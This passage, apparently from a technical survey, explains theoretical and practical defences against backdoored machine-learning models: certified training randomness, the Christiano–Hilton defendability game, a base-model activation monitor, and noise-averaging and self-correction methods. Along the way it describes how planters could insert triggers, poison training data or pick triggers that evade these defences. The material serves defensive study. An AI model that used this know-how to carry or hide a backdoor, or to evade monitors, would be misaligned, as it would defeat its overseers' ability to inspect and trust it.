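The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues plant a trigger by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so an inspector who controls their source can prevent it from being planted.

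They suggest three ways to do this. The client can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them together. In a simple version of the last option, each server commits to a secret list of random bits. Then the servers all reveal their lists and add them position by position, keeping only whether each total is odd or even. The result is perfectly random as long as at least one server is honest, because no other server could see the honest list before committing to its own.

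This defeats the Fourier-feature backdoor because the key only works if it brings every random feature close to a half-integer. For any given key, an honestly drawn feature lands within 0.05 of a half-integer about 10% of the time, so the probability that 1,000 of them all do is about $10^{-1000}$. A planter who has to accept honestly drawn features could search for a key that fits them, but finding one is hard even when it exists. The same reasoning applies to the network of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose natural solutions are just as hard to find.

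Certified random numbers are useful only if the supplier also proves that it used them and followed the agreed training procedure. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation was done correctly without the client having to repeat it. A complete proof of the training would also rule out the black-box backdoor that checks for a digital signature, because the agreed procedure would never add such a check. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

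A more serious limit, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is that these proofs suit a client who knows exactly how to train the model and only needs someone else's computers. Many clients also pay for expertise, so the supplier chooses the data, the architecture and the training method. A supplier who slipped 250 poisoned documents into the data could then train with perfectly random numbers and prove every step correct. The proof would show that the model came from the recorded procedure, including the poisoned documents.

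### Judging a single input

An inspector who monitors a model in use eventually sees the trigger, although nobody says which input it is. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some agreed class.
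2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other random inputs. A class of functions is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

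The attacker must choose $f$ before learning the trigger, or the defender's task would be hopeless. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an honest function that returns yes on the trigger and a backdoored function that returns yes on some other random input. Either way, the defender would see a function that returns yes on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could not tell whether the function was backdoored.

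#### Learning and voting

Without a limit on computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, functions that say yes to every number above some cutoff have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer to a single number, but no such function says yes to 3 and no to 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that for large $d$, the best possible confidence is

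$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$.

The defender predicts the answer on the suspicious input from the function's answers on other inputs, then checks whether the function agrees. The defender first runs the function on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, few enough that there is at least an 80% chance that they include no altered inputs. A learning algorithm uses these answers to make the prediction. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and raises an alarm if the function disagrees with the majority prediction. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs, and the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

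The limit comes from classes that are too flexible. Suppose a class can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, and the honest function labels them at random. An attacker can then reverse the label of one input, which is only $1/d$ of them, and the other labels contain no information about the original label.

A very rare trigger is hard to find by testing outputs on sampled inputs, but once it arrives, its rarity makes it easier to recognise as an isolated exception. However, for a model with a billion weights, the guarantee requires triggers to be much rarer than one input in a billion, because the VC dimension of common neural networks is at least about as large as their number of weights.

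The same strategy would also raise an alarm at a natural trigger, if the natural trigger is also an isolated exception in an honest function. This barely affects the defender's score, because an ordinary random input almost never hits one. Someone who only wants to block strange behaviour would welcome the alarm. But an alarm in real use would not show whether anyone had planted the trigger.

#### When the defender has limited time

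The learning algorithm behind the general theorem takes exponential time, but if a class of functions has a fast learning algorithm, the same voting strategy gives a fast defence. Christiano and colleagues also show that defence can be easier than learning.

Their most natural example is the decision tree, which answers by checking one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and every tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 with probability $2^{-30}$, so it reaches any leaf that deep less than once in a million times. If the honest tree answers the trigger at depth $a$ and the backdoored tree answers it at depth $b$, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits they checked, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If they may disagree on at most a fraction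 $\varepsilon=2^{-60}$, then $a+b$ must be at least 60. The honest depth is almost certainly below 30, so the backdoored depth must be above 30. The defender only has to run the tree on the suspicious input and check how deep it goes.

No fast defence exists for general programs, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the honest function is an obfuscated program whose answers look random. The attacker reverses one answer and obfuscates the program again, using a special key that reveals nothing about the correct answer. To a fast defender, that answer looks equally likely to be right or wrong. Someone with the original key could compute the correct answer and catch the trigger at once. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the full training process could similarly make up for obfuscation in a trained model.

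Their guarantees apply only to attackers whose method works for a randomly chosen trigger. An attacker who wants a model to write insecure code in one particular year doesn't need such a method.

#### Monitoring with a base model

Practical monitors can combine the triggered input with a reference model. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, take the strongest directions in the difference, and measure how far the fine-tuned model's activity lies along each one. Their monitor records the highest and lowest values on ordinary inputs and flags any input with a value outside that range. Across nine test setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs the first time they appeared and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

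If all the inputs so far are ordinary, the $n$th one sets a new high or low along a given direction with probability at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. This method uses 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers, so the rate is guaranteed to be below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate should fall faster, because one unusual input will often set several records at once.

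Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the monitor without subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, which shows how much the monitor relies on its reference. Even with the subtraction, results were less consistent for broader changes. In models trained to forget a subject, the monitor caught between 36% and 95% of questions about that subject.

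### Defences that skip detection

A user may not care whether a model has a backdoor as long as the backdoor doesn't work. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a defence that runs the model on several noisy copies of an input and averages the answers. A small change to the input then makes little difference to the average, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs are nearly the same.

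For example, suppose the answers lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Moving the input by a distance $t$ can change the average answer by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of noisy copies before and after the move. This limit is 0.04 when $t=0.1\sigma$ and 0.68 when $t=2\sigma$.

This protection requires no assumption about the model, and the number of runs does not grow with the size of the input. To show that the averaged answers stay accurate, Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that the correct answers and the distribution of inputs are smooth, meaning they change only gradually. Accuracy also falls as $\sigma$ increases, so the defender needs a good estimate of the trigger's size, and a planter who knows $\sigma$ can choose a larger trigger. Many triggers are not small changes in the sense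 this defense requires. Replacing one year with another in a prompt barely edits the text but changes its meaning, and no obvious noise would hide the difference between the two years without obscuring everything else in the prompt.

Averaging also assumes that the answers near an input are mostly right. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to spot fraudulent returns. The supplier could secretly make the model approve any return that resembles one favoured person's. This would affect too few returns for an accuracy test to detect, but the model would give the same wrong answer for every noisy copy of that person's return.

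#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model on random inputs that may be far from the input in question. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without first detecting them.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but 15% of its answers, scattered at random, are wrong. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 80. The program computes 37 + 80, which is 17 modulo 100, then 45 − 80, which is 65, and finally 17 + 65, which is 82. The result is right if all three answers are right, which happens about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with other random numbers and takes the most common result, an error is very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 itself wrong.

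This extends to models that predict a number when the correct answer is close to a linear function of $n$ inputs. To check the prediction at a point $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, runs the model on both and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to $x^*$. Each random point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all allowed inputs, so it probably avoids whatever the planter altered. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of runs does not depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data.

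The drawback is a loss of precision. In a ball of radius 1 with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If $x^*$ is at the centre, the two random points are typically about 0.99 from it but only about 0.01 from each other. Extending a line from two points so close together to $x^*$ magnifies any error in the model's answers at those points about 100 times. The general theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the model is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on nearly all inputs. For polynomials of degree $r$, the error can grow by a factor of order $(nr^2)^r$, which is more than 700 million when $n=100$ and $r=3$.

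A second method replaces the entire model. It applies to yes-or-no functions of random bits that are weighted sums of a limited number of parities, each with a substantial weight. The defender uses the suspect model only to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. Shallow decision trees are one example, and for some of them the method is much faster than any known way of learning from random examples alone. But the suspect model must already be extremely accurate. For trees with 100 input bits and a depth of about $\log_2 100$, it can be wrong on fewer than three inputs in a million under the theorem.

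Both methods aim to produce nearly the same result whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivered. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for the second method in terms of total variation distance. The cleaned model has almost the same distribution whether or not the original had a backdoor, so almost nothing the planter chose can survive. The first method gives a weaker guarantee, because the planter may still be able to shift an answer within the allowed error.

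The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on trusted examples, so the only security assumption is about the task. This assumption is unavoidable because, if the correct answers have no structure, the defender learns no more from running the suspect model on chosen inputs than from the same number of random labelled examples, and cleaning the model takes about as much work as training a new one.

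Nobody knows of a suitable structure for language models, one that would let the defender replace a prompt with random prompts whose answers determine the right answer to the original. Rewording each prompt before it reaches the model is a rough substitute. It would probably break a trigger that depends on an exact string, but it would do little against a trigger such as the year, because a good rewording keeps the meaning.
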